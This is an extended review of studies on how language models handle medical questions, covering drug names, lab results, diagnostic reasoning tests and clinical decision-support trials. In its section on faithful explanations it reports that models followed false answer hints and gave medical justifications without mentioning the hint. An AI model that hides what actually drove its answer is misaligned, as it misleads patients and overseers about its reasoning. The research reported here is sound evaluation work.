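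In Zhu, Mou and Chen's *Can the ChatGPT and other large language models with internet-connected database solve* (2023), one question came from a man whose prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood marker, was still high after surgeons had removed his prostate. The models misread his situation, and some replies included a warning that a PSA test can't by itself diagnose prostate cancer. That is true, but he had already been diagnosed, and after surgery the test is used to monitor the disease.

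### Drug names

*Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2024) replaced generic drug names with brand names in exam questions, and physicians checked that the questions still made sense. Accuracy fell by an average of 4%, and Llama 3 70B's fell from 76.6% to 69.7%. Yet the larger models could match brand and generic names more than 97% of the time when asked directly. They would have passed a restatement test on the names and still made errors, much as the GPT-4 models did when they explained why Tylenol was safer than acetaminophen.

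Gallifant and colleagues suspect that models had memorised some of the questions. Nearly all the questions from one exam, MedQA, overlapped with a large public training dataset. About a third of those from the other exam did, and that exam showed the larger drop. A model may still recognise a memorised question after one name in it changes. If so, the drop on unfamiliar questions from real patients could be larger than the average drop.

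Models can also guess what a drug does from the end of its name. The ending "-cillin", for example, marks a group of antibiotics. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, attached real endings to invented beginnings, producing names such as "dimicillin", and tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini. The models treated these names as real drugs more often than fully invented names. The danger is that the model doesn't mention that the drug may not exist. Inferring that "dimicillin" sounds like an antibiotic is reasonable, and a pharmacist would do the same. Of 70 replies that accepted an invented drug, 79% contained information traceable to real drugs.

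Mo's team then measured how much a model relies on the ending of a real drug's name. They compared the probability of the right answer for the real name, for a name with only its ending kept, and for a wholly invented name:

affix score = (ending only − invented) ÷ (real name − invented)

If these probabilities were 90%, 70% and 10%, the score would be 60/80, or 0.75, so the ending alone would account for three quarters of what the model gets from the name. The team averaged the score over ten invented versions of each name.

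Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) reports that Olmo 3, Ai2's own open model, showed little sign of drug-specific knowledge for between 51% and 59% of the drugs. For another 12% to 18%, it seemed to rely mainly on the ending of the drug's name. In one case, the model described antazoline, an antihistamine, as if it worked like naphazoline, a decongestant.

These figures come from a small model with 7 billion parameters, and the 653 drugs were chosen as examples to cover the list of endings, not because patients take them most. Olmo's drug-specific knowledge was somewhat greater for names that appeared often in its training text, so the risk is probably greatest for rare medicines. The measure requires access to a model's probabilities, so many commercial systems could not be tested.

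Larger models do well on questions about prescriptions. In *Human-Level and Beyond* (2025), Grok-4 answered 94.1% of multiple-choice questions on prescription review correctly, compared with 90.2% for the most senior group of pharmacists. Gemma 3 27B answered only 62.7% correctly. A developer who chooses a small model to save money may therefore introduce errors that the best models rarely make.

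### Lab results, scans and long documents

Current models read well-presented lab results accurately, though a patient's photograph of a crumpled printout is a harder test. Ulutaş and Pekmezci (2026), in *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support*, gave 100 textbook cases to ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. The main diagnosis fully matched the reference in 88%, 84% and 82% of cases, and two blinded experts found advice that was clearly unsafe or against guidelines in 2%, 4% and 5%. The cases came from a published book that the models may have seen in training, and the prompts asked for answers suitable for a senior trainee doctor.

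A model can also read lab results accurately but leave out the most important one. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) describes a model that identified most of a cancer patient's lab results but omitted a very high lactate level, a sign that tissues may lack oxygen. A restatement test would catch this omission only if it required the model to list every abnormal value.

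For scans, *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (2026) reports 98% accuracy on factual explanations but 82% on tasks that required interpretation. This suggests that the models, which included GPT-4o mini, Grok and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made most of their errors in interpreting the facts. The models also rated their confidence at least 8 out of 10 in most of their safety-critical errors, from 61.5% for Claude to 100% for Grok, so a patient can't rely on a confident tone to tell a correct explanation from a dangerous one.

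In long documents, models must also find the relevant passage. *FDARxBench* (Xiong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about official US drug labels and found substantial gaps in retrieving information from long texts and in basing answers on the label. A patient's record can be harder still, because a later entry may cancel an earlier one. If a record lists a penicillin allergy in 2015 and a test that ruled it out in 2022, a model that finds only the first entry will quote the record accurately but be wrong about the patient. If nobody entered the test result, the error is in the record, and a model can't correct it by reading more carefully.

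Some kinds of misreading have therefore become much rarer. In 2023, Lahat and colleagues saw a model fail to recognise the name of a common test, which seems unlikely in newer models given the 2026 results on textbook cases. Larger models could already match most drug names in 2024. Missing units are more likely to remain a problem, because the model has to ask about them and newer models still often answer vague messages without asking. Errors in the order of events also persisted after the first chatbots. In the 2025 Boston study, AMIE described a past operation as upcoming.

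### Summaries, structured fields and look-ups

Asking the patient to confirm a summary uses the restatement test as a safety check. Patients can easily spot a summary that says a past operation has not happened yet or attributes their mother's cancer to the wrong person, but they are less able to notice that the application has misread "DD". The benefit of AMIE's summaries has not been measured.

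Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn (2026), in *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, set out to illustrate a related approach, in which a model helps the patient redraft the question to include key safety information. In their scenario, a 23-year-old woman asks about retinoids for acne. Pregnancy is the obvious fact to add, because some of these drugs can cause severe birth defects. A single scenario cannot show how often this approach would prevent harm.

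Structured fields are a more direct remedy for misunderstood numbers. A form that requires a unit would make the meaning of "7.0" clear, and a range check could flag a glucose of 7.0 mg/dL before it reached the model. The general evidence for structured input is weaker than this reasoning. Khosravi and colleagues conclude that unstructured or ambiguous input reduces accuracy, but they cite only two sources, one of which is the conference paper about bridges.

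Some experimental evidence supports looking up medical terms. In *The Potential Clinical Utility of the Customized Large Language Model in Gastroenterology* (2024), a customised version of GPT-4o answered eight of 15 Korean questions correctly, and ten after the researchers replaced the Korean medical terms with English ones. The system searched textbooks by matching words, and one of the books was in English, so the English terms may have helped it find relevant passages more than they helped it understand the questions. Two extra correct answers are also too few to show how large the benefit is.

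A drug database would show that "dimicillin" does not exist, but matching real brand names to generic names takes care. Gallifant and colleagues started with 2,271 generic drugs linked to 6,961 brand names and needed several rounds of expert checking to produce reliable pairs. *Knowledge-augmented Agentic AI for Mental Health Medication Information Seeking* (2026) uses an LLM to list the brand names instead. Its prompt limits the list to drugs for illnesses of the nervous system, to exclude unrelated products that share a name. If the LLM lists a wrong brand name, however, the error carries through the look-up.

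### Does the model have to understand?

The two reviews differ on whether LLMs understand medicine. Busch and colleagues take good exam results as a sign that general models can comprehend complex cases to a professional standard, but warn that memorised questions can inflate these results. Khosravi and colleagues report the view that models only mimic language, without genuine understanding.

An application's safety depends on whether it gets the facts right and uses them correctly, including when one of them changes. If "my mother had breast cancer" becomes "I had breast cancer", both its restatement of the history and its advice should change to match. Testing for this is easier than testing whether the model understands, and people who disagree about what understanding is can still agree on how often a model passes.

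One objection is that a model without real understanding might pass every test and then fail on something new. The work on drug names shows that this worry is reasonable, because a model that relies on "-cillin" answers correctly until it meets a name that breaks the pattern. Asking Olmo to explain its answers would not have exposed the shortcut. Mo and colleagues examined 70 drugs for which the ending dominated. Olmo chose the right definition for 56 of them but mentioned the ending in only three of those cases. Testing with invented names exposed the shortcut, and the researchers did not first have to decide whether Olmo understood what a drug is.

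## Medical reasoning: what the tests show and what they do not

Medical reasoning means revising the likelihood of several explanations as findings arrive, and choosing actions based on their consequences. *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines clinical reasoning similarly, as repeatedly gathering evidence, weighing diagnoses and deciding on treatment. A model can read every fact in a message correctly and still reason badly.

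The likelihood-ratio rule from the headache example covers revision. Choosing an action also requires weighing what each mistake would cost. Suppose that leaving a patient with a brain bleed at home does 49 times as much harm as sending a patient without one to hospital. If p is the probability of a bleed, going to hospital does less expected harm when:

49 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

This holds for any p above 2%, the threshold in that example. A patient with a 9% risk should therefore go to hospital, even though a harmless headache is by far the most likely explanation. A model that acts only on the most likely diagnosis would keep this patient at home.

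A model can reach the same answers as reasoning would by simpler means. It can recall a fact, such as that a sudden, severe headache can mean a bleed, or it can match a question to one from its training text and give the answer that went with it. High exam scores can come from any mixture of recall, recognition and reasoning. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on Japan's national medical exam, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell how the models reached their answers.

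### The argument from altered questions

Sceptics argue that the scores come largely from recognition:

1. A system that reasons keeps its accuracy when a tester removes familiar cues.
2. Language models lose accuracy when a tester removes them.
3. So their exam scores reflect recognition more than reasoning.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) supplied the best-known evidence for the second step in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They replaced the right option in 100 multiple-choice questions from the MedQA exam set with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them. Six models answered both versions of these 68 questions in March and April 2025, with instructions to reason step by step.

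| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Share of original score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 10% |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 47% |

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason before answering, lost the least accuracy. The sample is small, and DeepSeek-R1 answered six fewer questions correctly. The published confidence intervals also seem to be based on 74 questions instead of 68, since every limit is a multiple of 1/74. Neither problem is large enough to explain the larger drops.

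### Does a drop in accuracy show a lack of reasoning?

The first premise is too strong, because the alteration makes the questions harder even for a solver that reasons. The solver can answer the original version by finding one option that fits, but has to reject every other option in the altered version. If there are four wrong options and the solver judges each one correctly 95% of the time, independently, it rejects all four only 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

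That is close to the scores of the two reasoning models, so their losses could come entirely from the harder format. GPT-4o's 48.5% is harder to explain this way, because on the same assumptions the model would have to accept each wrong option about 17% of the time. People would probably lose accuracy too, but Bedi and colleagues did not test people on the questions, so the models' drop cannot be compared with a human one.

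Some of the altered questions may also be flawed. The clinician who checked them rejected 32 of the 100, which suggests that this change easily spoils a question, and a second clinician might have rejected more. Medical exams often ask for the best next step, and once that step is removed from the options, the second best may be acceptable.

None of the six models lost half of its original score, so the conclusion would not follow for any of them even if the whole loss came from missing cues. But the answers that stayed correct don't prove reasoning either. A model that had memorised "reassurance" as the answer to a question could choose "none of the other answers" just because "reassurance" was missing from the options.

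Gallifant and colleagues replaced generic drug names with brand names, which removed a familiar cue without changing the format of the question. Accuracy fell by 4% on average, less than Bedi and colleagues found. The two studies used different models and questions, but the contrast suggests that format contributes a good deal to the larger drops in the Bedi study.

In the 2026 test by Handler, Bedi and Shah, the list of options contained no correct answer. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 could decline to answer, but on one exam they usually picked a wrong option. The missing answer means the test is not an exact repetition of the earlier one, but the result suggests that models newer than those of early 2025 still tend to choose from whatever options they are given. This tendency is dangerous when a patient asks "Is it a migraine or a tension headache?" and the cause is neither.

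### Diagnosis from a full case

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026) provides the most detailed evidence against the sceptics. It reports six experiments comparing OpenAI's o1-preview and o1, both from late 2024, with physicians. (Brodeur is also first author of the AMIE clinic study, which is a separate paper.)

The first test used 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. o1-preview included the correct diagnosis in its list in 78.3% of cases and ranked it first in 52%. On 101 of the cases, the model did better than a physician baseline from earlier research.

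These cases are public, so the model might have seen them in training. Brodeur and colleagues therefore compared its accuracy on cases from before and after its training data ended. It scored 79.8% on the older cases and 73.5% on the newer ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Judging by the percentages, there were only 34 newer cases, too few to rule out a modest benefit from memorization, but memorization can't account for most of the score.

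Another experiment used the unedited records of 76 randomly selected patients from a Boston emergency department. At three points during each patient's stay, the model and two experienced physicians each gave a second opinion in the form of a list of diagnoses. Two other physicians graded the lists and could rarely tell whether a list came from a person or a model.

| Exact or very close diagnosis | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
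|---|---|---|---|
| At triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| At admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

Recognizing old exam questions is unlikely to explain this result, since the cases were hospital records, not published puzzles. The lead over the better physician was nine patients at triage and had almost disappeared by admission. The graders gave the same score only 54% of the time, which adds some noise.

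The published version of the preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) dropped the word "superhuman" from its title. The findings are more mixed than that word implied. At triage, o1-preview included a median of 92% of "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous conditions a doctor must consider first, which was not significantly better than GPT-4 or the physicians. On six older, previously unpublished cases, its median score was 97%, against 74% for physicians using ordinary resources, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

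Outside experts mostly praised the study but disputed how broadly its findings apply. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey pointed out that the model gave second opinions and made no decisions in the emergency room. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield noted that the team had not analysed which patients the model got wrong. If its errors were concentrated among older people or those with unusual symptoms, a good average result would hide that pattern.

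Other systems have done well with written cases. Google's AMIE outperformed unassisted physicians on more than 300 of the journal's cases, according to NEJM Clinician. The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine, reports that Microsoft makes a similar claim about its own system.

These findings concern facts that somebody has already collected. In the comparison by Mohamed and colleagues, where resident physicians and models had to question the same simulated patient, the physicians were right far more often. The sample was small and most of the models were different from those discussed above, but a patient at home is closer to that situation than to an emergency department where nurses take notes.

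### Revising a judgement when new facts arrive

Medical educators use the script concordance test to assess how people revise a diagnostic judgment. Examinees read a short case and a possible diagnosis, then receive one new fact and judge how much more or less likely it makes the diagnosis. The score reflects how closely their answers match those of an expert panel (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, *Script Concordance Tests*, 2008).

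In the usual scoring, an answer earns the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. Suppose the diagnosis is a brain bleed and the new fact is that the pain built up over an afternoon. If six of ten experts answer "less likely", three "much less likely" and one "no change", these answers earn 1, 0.5 and 0.17 points. A model that scores 68% may have lost points for adjusting the likelihood in the right direction but too far, so the score doesn't mean it was wrong about a third of the time.

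McCoy and colleagues assembled 750 such questions from ten collections and compared models' answers with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 fully trained physicians. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises the published 2025 results for ten models. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%. Three other models trained to reason did worse than GPT-4o: o1-preview (58.2%), DeepSeek R1 (55.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (52.1%). The reasoning models matched or beat students on several of the exams but did worse than senior residents and fully trained physicians.

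The errors are more informative than the ranking. Models too often chose the extreme answers and failed to recognise when a new fact should change nothing, treating facts with a likelihood ratio near 1 as if the ratio were much higher or lower. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, an earlier account of the same project with four models, described it as surprising that o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o, the reverse of their order on other medical tests.

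Comparisons with physicians on this test have a built-in problem, however, because physicians also set the standard, and someone trained like the panel will tend to agree with it even where it is wrong. Brodeur and colleagues instead used ranges that experts had derived from published research. They asked o1-preview to estimate the probability of a disease before and after a test result in five primary care cases, and compared its estimates with those ranges. A national sample of 553 clinicians had already answered the same questions.

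Clinicians' estimates varied much more than the model's. In one case, involving reduced blood flow to the heart, o1-preview's estimate after the test result was substantially closer to the reference than the clinicians' estimates were. So the same model did worse than trained physicians when judged against expert opinion, but at least as well as clinicians when judged against published evidence. Five cases are too few to show which result is more typical. The cases also involved numerical estimates for well-studied tests, whereas much of what a patient adds in conversation has no published likelihood ratio.

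The models in both tests date from 2025 or earlier. OncoRounds suggests that newer models differ widely in how well they correct early errors. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all of its own, while another model corrected almost none.

### Choosing a treatment

A model can diagnose well and still recommend the wrong action. In the January 2026 test of ChatGPT Health, several replies correctly named diabetic ketoacidosis but advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. The models in the Oxford trial, working alone, were also much better at naming a relevant condition than at choosing the right level of care. Part of that difference may come from the scoring, which accepted any condition on the doctors' list but only one level of care.

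Brodeur and colleagues found the opposite, at least in written cases. In the study's most quoted result, o1-preview scored a median of 89% on five cases about managing a patient's care, compared with 42% for GPT-4, 41% for physicians who could use GPT-4 and 34% for physicians with ordinary resources.

The scoring may explain part of the result. allenlimd argues in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the marking scheme adds up points over 22 items and deducts none for excessive or wrong tests. If every item were worth the same, an answer that listed 20 of them would score 91%, while a physician who named only the eight most important would score 36%. A patient who followed the longer answer might undergo a dozen unnecessary tests. Brodeur told Fortune (2026) that AI tends to suggest unnecessary testing, which could do more harm than good.

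This objection doesn't invalidate the result, because GPT-4 could have benefited from the same marking scheme but scored less than half as much as o1-preview. Marking the same answers again with a penalty for harmful or pointless steps would show how much of o1-preview's lead remains.

Language models score lower when tested against expert opinion, especially where the evidence is limited. *St. Gallen International Breast Cancer Consensus-Based Clinical Decision Validation* compared three models with a panel of breast cancer specialists on 139 questions. The models matched the panel 84% to 88% of the time on the 25 questions where at least 80% of the panel agreed, but only 54% to 59% of the time on the other 114.

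The specialists also disagreed with one another on those questions. If 60% of a panel favours one treatment, a specialist chosen at random agrees with the majority only 60% of the time. The study didn't compare the models' agreement with that of individual specialists, so it can't show that the models judge uncertain cases worse than an individual expert does.

Advice to patients varies a great deal between products. In *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication*, four chatbots each gave a first reply to 40 scenarios about straightening teeth. ChatGPT matched the majority of experts in 33 scenarios, Claude in 27, Copilot in 17 and Gemini in 15. Reviewers coded 49 of the 68 replies that differed from the majority as a safety concern. The experts agreed only moderately with one another.

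In *Dr. ChatGPT is getting remarkably good at diagnosing health problems*, the physician Andrew Parsons argues more broadly that doctors should stay in charge of treatment. He describes two 68-year-old men with the same slow-growing prostate cancer, whom a model given only their biopsy results could not tell apart. One is otherwise healthy and chooses treatment because he can't bear to leave a cancer untreated. The other has advanced heart failure, which threatens him sooner than the tumour does, so his doctor recommends monitoring.

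That is a good description of the task, but it concerns missing information more than faulty reasoning. A patient could tell an application about the heart failure and the fear of waiting, or the application could ask. Parsons does not test what a model would recommend with that information. The calculation at the start of this section has the same gap, because someone has to supply the figure of 49, and for many treatments only the patient can provide such a figure.

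### Recognising that information is insufficient

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 teaching cases from the *MSD Manual*. The models worked through each case in stages, first listing the conditions that could explain the opening findings, then choosing tests, making a final diagnosis and planning the patient's care.

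According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, all the models got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time, but they often failed more than 80% of the time when listing possible diagnoses early on. Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle too soon on a single answer, while clinicians keep several possibilities open.

The 80% failure rate overstates how often the models misjudged individual conditions, because a list counted as correct only if it contained every right condition and no wrong one. If a question offers ten conditions and a model judges each correctly 85% of the time, it gets the whole list right only about 20% of the time. In the study's regression, accuracy on these questions was about 21 percentage points lower than on final diagnoses. The gap between the failure rates is far larger, so the regression must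 have given some credit for partly correct lists.

A failed list also doesn't show that the model settled too early, because the list could have included too many conditions. The study had no physicians for comparison. Its tests also ran with optional reasoning modes off, although a patient using a current chatbot may well have one on.

Other results suggest the opposite. In the emergency department records, o1's lead over physicians was greatest at triage, when the least information was available. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, a study of ward records for patients with acute poisoning, DeepSeek scored 4.98 out of 5 for its lists of possible conditions, but physicians did better at stating the current diagnosis. GPT-5.1 tended to list the right diagnosis but not put it first. Raters in that study scored how good each list was, so a long list did not lower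 the score. Under the rules Rao and colleagues used, one extra condition could make a list fail. Whether models are judged good or bad at differential diagnosis therefore depends heavily on how their lists are scored.

Listing possible causes is also a different skill from noticing when there isn't yet enough information to give advice. Handler and colleagues' HealthBench results measure the second skill more directly. When a vague question contained no danger signs, all five models usually answered too early. A model could write an excellent list of causes for "terrible headache since lunch" and still tell the patient to lie down before asking how quickly the pain came on.

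### A convincing explanation may not be the real one

Many chatbots explain their advice, and patients may take the explanation as evidence of sound reasoning. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the answer. An explanation can be faithful or unfaithful whether the answer is right or wrong. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* describes one case in which flawed reasoning led to the correct answer and another in which Llama 3.3 70B reasoned partly correctly but got the answer wrong. In OncoRounds, too, a good reasoning trace did not guarantee a correct diagnosis.

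High marks for written reasoning are limited evidence of reasoning ability. In one of the experiments by Brodeur and colleagues, o1-preview earned a perfect score for documenting its reasoning in 78 of 80 responses, while experienced physicians did so in 28 of 80. The scale measures how well someone sets out an argument on paper, so busy physicians who reason well but write little may score lower.

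In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested the faithfulness of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by changing the input and checking whether the answer and explanation also changed. They used 100 MedQA questions for three experiments.

In the first test, each model answered a question in up to five steps and quoted the words in the question that supported each step. Afolabi and colleagues then hid one quotation at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed only 10% to 12% of the time, which they take as a sign that the predictions did not depend on many of the stated reasons.

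The test is weaker than it looks because it hides only part of the question, and the model can build a new argument from the rest. In the published example, about a baby with a rare immune disorder, hiding the first mention of "recurrent bacterial infections" leaves a second mention of his infections in the next sentence. The baby also has silver hair and unusual white blood cells. A doctor who relied on all three findings would keep the diagnosis after losing one.

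Afolabi and colleagues also conclude that hiding evidence improved answers more often than it harmed them. However, they compared the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong, and there were far more right answers. By their rates, hiding a quotation from GPT-5 made about 4.6 right answers wrong per 100 questions and about 2.5 wrong answers right. The figures are roughly 8 and 2.4 for Gemini, and 9.5 and 2 for Claude. The quoted facts mattered on balance, although often not individually.

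The second experiment tested whether the models would copy a pattern in the answers instead of working out the question. The team showed each model three worked examples in which the right answer was always option B, then asked a question with a different right answer. The models wrongly chose B only 1% to 2% of the time, so the pattern hardly affected them.

The third experiment gives much stronger evidence of unfaithful explanations. The team added a false hint to each question, such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" when B was wrong.

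| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint | Followed the wrong hint | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

The models usually worked out the answer without the hint, so following it doesn't show that they couldn't. A user who says which answer is correct may also seem to know. The problem is that GPT-5 and Gemini gave medical reasons for choices that the hint had caused and never mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations but followed it just as often in those cases. A simple text search detected these mentions and may have missed subtle ones.

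The study didn't test weaker hints, such as a patient writing "I'm sure it's just a migraine." If these have the same effect, the patient will receive a plausible medical argument for their own guess and mistake it for an independent opinion.

Five physicians and ten lay people rated the models' replies to 30 questions from the r/AskDocs forum. Physicians gave GPT-5 an average of 4.03 out of 5 for medical accuracy, Claude 3.65 and Gemini 3.49. Lay people ranked the models in the reverse order for ease of understanding, with Gemini at 4.20, Claude at 4.03 and GPT-5 at 3.83. They trusted GPT-5 (3.98) and Claude (3.91) about equally. The panel was small, its lay members were about 25 years old on average, and a limit on the length of Claude's replies may have lowered its scores for completeness.

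These ratings measure whether a reply is sound and persuasive. Neither group could observe how the model had produced the reply, so the ratings can't measure faithfulness. They do suggest that patients would struggle to tell which adviser is less accurate. Physicians' impressions are also limited. When Xu and colleagues had 37 physicians evaluate case analyses, the models' perceived ability rose with their benchmark scores, but by less at higher scores.

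### Does "cannot reason medically" still fit?

Language models can now often diagnose new patients correctly from a full written case. A late-2024 model equalled or beat experienced physicians on unpublished emergency records, which a system that merely recognised exam questions would be unlikely to do. Whether the underlying process counts as "reasoning" matters less to a patient than whether it works on new cases.

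The 2025 models appear to overreact to new facts when revising a judgement, rather than being unable to revise it. The evidence is too old to show whether the strongest models of December 2026 still do this. Testing them on the 750 script concordance questions would be an inexpensive way to find out, preferably with published likelihood ratios as a second standard where available.

On treatment, models agree well with experts where the evidence is clear. Their scores on harder decisions don't support a general conclusion about ability, because the high scores come from a test that ignores the harm of overtreatment and the low ones come from questions on which experts also disagree. Errors in judging how urgently a patient needs care are firmer evidence of a weakness, because a model that has identified ketoacidosis has already done the harder part of the task.

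"Cannot" is closest to the truth when applied to recognising that information is insufficient, but "often does not" is more accurate even there. Models can withhold a conclusion, but they do it at the wrong times. Those that answered vague questions too early did so much less often when a message contained signs of urgency, and some of the models that Mohamed and colleagues tested hedged even when they had enough evidence.

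## From limitations to limits on clinical use

The faults described so far support an argument against letting a chatbot advise patients on its own:

1. Advice that can cause serious harm must be adequate, and it must be stable for patients with the same medical facts.
2. Present applications do not reliably meet that standard.
3. No later check catches the failures.
4. So these applications should not give such advice unsupervised.

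Each premise faces a serious objection, and the reply to it narrows what the argument can prove.

### Would patients be better off without the advice?

The first premise sets a standard that doesn't account for what patients would do otherwise. Many would search the web, and some would get no care. GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026) reports on a commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine* that attributes the growing use of chatbots more to poor access to healthcare than to a liking for the technology. For someone who can't reach a doctor, advice that is usually right may be a large improvement, even if it varies.

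Suppose 1,000 people have an emergency and 600 of them would go to hospital without any advice. An application tells 80% of the 1,000 to go, regardless of what they had planned, and everyone follows its advice, so 800 go. The application has helped 320 people who would have stayed at home, but it has kept 120 people at home who would have gone. If 900 would have gone anyway, the same application helps 80 people and harms 180.

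An application's value therefore depends on both its accuracy and how well its users would have judged the problem without it. The Oxford trial found no benefit over people's usual sources, but these included the National Health Service's website, so the result is weak evidence about people who have no other source of advice. An average benefit also doesn't settle whether harming 120 people to help 320 is acceptable. Regulators accept such trade-offs for medicines when they know how many people are helped and how many are harmed, but the Oxford trial measured only the net effect, in people who were playing a role.

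A limit on the risk of harmful advice is easier to defend than a requirement that an application give consistent answers. That risk would have to be low for every patient, including those who describe their symptoms badly, and lower than the risk from the alternative they actually have. An application can give consistent answers and still be wrong, and doctors' answers vary too. Variation is mainly a warning sign, because when patients with the same clinical facts receive different levels of care, some of them have probably received the wrong one.

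The best objection to the second premise is that much of the evidence is old. The strongest current models are very consistent on easy questions, and even models from late 2024 could diagnose well from complete records. Some products may already meet the standard for some kinds of advice. But in the November 2026 interview tests, models still did much worse when they had to collect the facts themselves, although none of the models was a flagship. The evidence supports the weaker premise that nobody has shown that a current general chatbot meets the standard. This is enough for the conclusion only if the developer has to prove safety, as the maker of a medicine does. People who think critics should have to prove harm can accept the same evidence and reject the conclusion.

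A developer can counter the third premise by adding a human reviewer or by restricting the application to a task so narrow that ordinary software can check the result. Both remedies help, but how much depends on the use.

### Four uses with different risks

| Use | Limitation that matters most | Cost of an error | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| General education | Accepting a false belief in the question | Usually a misunderstanding, occasionally a harmful choice | The patient, by checking another source |
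| History-taking before a visit | Failing to ask | A gap in the doctor's information | The doctor, by asking again |
| Urgency advice | Failing to ask, and decision flips | Late emergency care or a needless trip to hospital | Often nobody, until the patient gets worse |
| Treatment advice | Misreading the patient's situation, or ignoring what a mistake would cost | A wrong dose, a harmful drug or an interrupted treatment | A pharmacist, if there is a prescription |

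Letting a language-model application provide general education without supervision is defensible, because an imperfect explanation of cholesterol rarely hurts anyone and the patient can compare it with other sources. However, a question can look educational when it is not. The woman with diabetes and a red toe asked how to take out a splinter, but she needed an urgent examination. An educational application therefore has to recognise when a question is about what to do next.

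If a chatbot misses a question when taking a history, this does little harm if the doctor treats its summary as a draft, but more if the doctor assumes that the chatbot has already covered the subject. Patients in the Boston study chatted with AMIE up to five days before their appointment, and someone who reports new chest pain can't wait that long for a doctor to read the summary. Even an application that only takes histories must therefore recognise emergencies.

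The argument is strongest for urgency advice. When an application wrongly tells a patient to stay at home, the conversation ends normally and the patient may leave a good rating. If the patient later arrives at a hospital, the staff may never hear about the application's advice. The danger would be smaller if the application could recommend more urgent care but never tell anyone that it is safe to wait. In the example with 1,000 emergencies, this restriction could protect some of the 120 people whom the application kept at home. Some patients would still take the lack of a warning as reassurance, and an application that sends too many people to hospital also causes harm.

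Treatment advice varies widely in difficulty. Choosing between surgery and monitoring for a slow-growing cancer depends on the patient's other illnesses and what the patient wants. Renewing a blood-pressure prescription depends on far fewer facts, most of which fixed rules can check. The approved and piloted services handle these simpler tasks.

### What happens when clinicians work with a model

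Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has produced some of the best measurements of clinicians working with an LLM. Its tool, AI Consult, checks clinicians' work by commenting on the notes they type during a visit. Clinicians decide whether to act on the comments, and patients never see the tool.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had access to AI Consult. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki et al., 2026) then tested whether patients did better. This randomised trial assigned 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025. The tool ran on GPT-4o.

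Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the result was compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because some clinics' patients were split so unevenly between the groups; one clinic supplied 329 patients to the AI group and only 24 to the control group. The tool could still have a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely.

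Expert reviewers did rate the AI group's notes more highly. The odds that they judged a recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high in the AI group as in the control group. Yet the trial found no clear difference in the correct use of antibiotics, in malaria prescribing or in the treatment of high blood pressure. A tool that comments on notes may improve the notes more than it improves care. This possibility also weakens the earlier study, because its reviewers judged errors from clinical records.

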